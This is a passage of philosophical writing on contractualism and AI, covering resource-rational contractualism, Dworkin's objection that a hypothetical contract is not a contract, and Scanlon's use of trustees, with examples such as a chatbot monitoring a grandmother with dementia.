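A developer can't negotiate with everyone about every new question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a system could often follow norms that people *would* agree to. Sydney Levine and co-authors, including Zhi-Xuan, developed this idea in 2025 as *resource-rational contractualism*. They propose that AI systems should approximate the agreements people would reach, using shortcuts that save effort but lose some accuracy. For example, a system might follow an established rule in a routine case and work through everyone's likely objections only when the stakes were high or the rule fitted badly.

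Ronald Dworkin objected to arguments from hypothetical agreement on the grounds that a hypothetical contract is not a contract. Suppose you would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because you didn't know what it was worth, and on Tuesday you find out that it is valuable. It would not be fair for a court to force you to sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because you would have agreed to on Monday.

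Scanlon can accept this, because on his view nobody is bound by a promise they never made. A principle has authority because of the reasons that support it, and imagining an agreement is a way of checking those reasons against each person's point of view. But an imagined agreement doesn't show that anybody consented. If a company asks a language model to predict what poorer students would accept, and the model underestimates how much the grant matters to them, the company may wrongly believe that the students have agreed. The students need a way to see and challenge the prediction.

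Some people can't take part in a negotiation, such as infants, people with advanced dementia and people not yet born, so their objections still have to be imagined. Scanlon's test includes them because it concerns the reasons people have, whether or not they state them, and he allows a trustee to object on their behalf. Suppose a family wants a chatbot to monitor a grandmother with dementia and report everything she says. She may be unable to explain why she minds, but a trustee could object that she has a strong interest in private conversation. The family might then accept a rule that the chatbot report only signs of danger.

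Trustees can be wrong or have interests of their own. The grandmother's relatives know her best, but they are the ones who want the reports. An independent trustee wouldn't have that motive but might know much less about what she cares about. The tenant whose landlord asks a chatbot to write to her also needs someone to consider her objections when the developer writes the rules, although she could speak for herself if asked.
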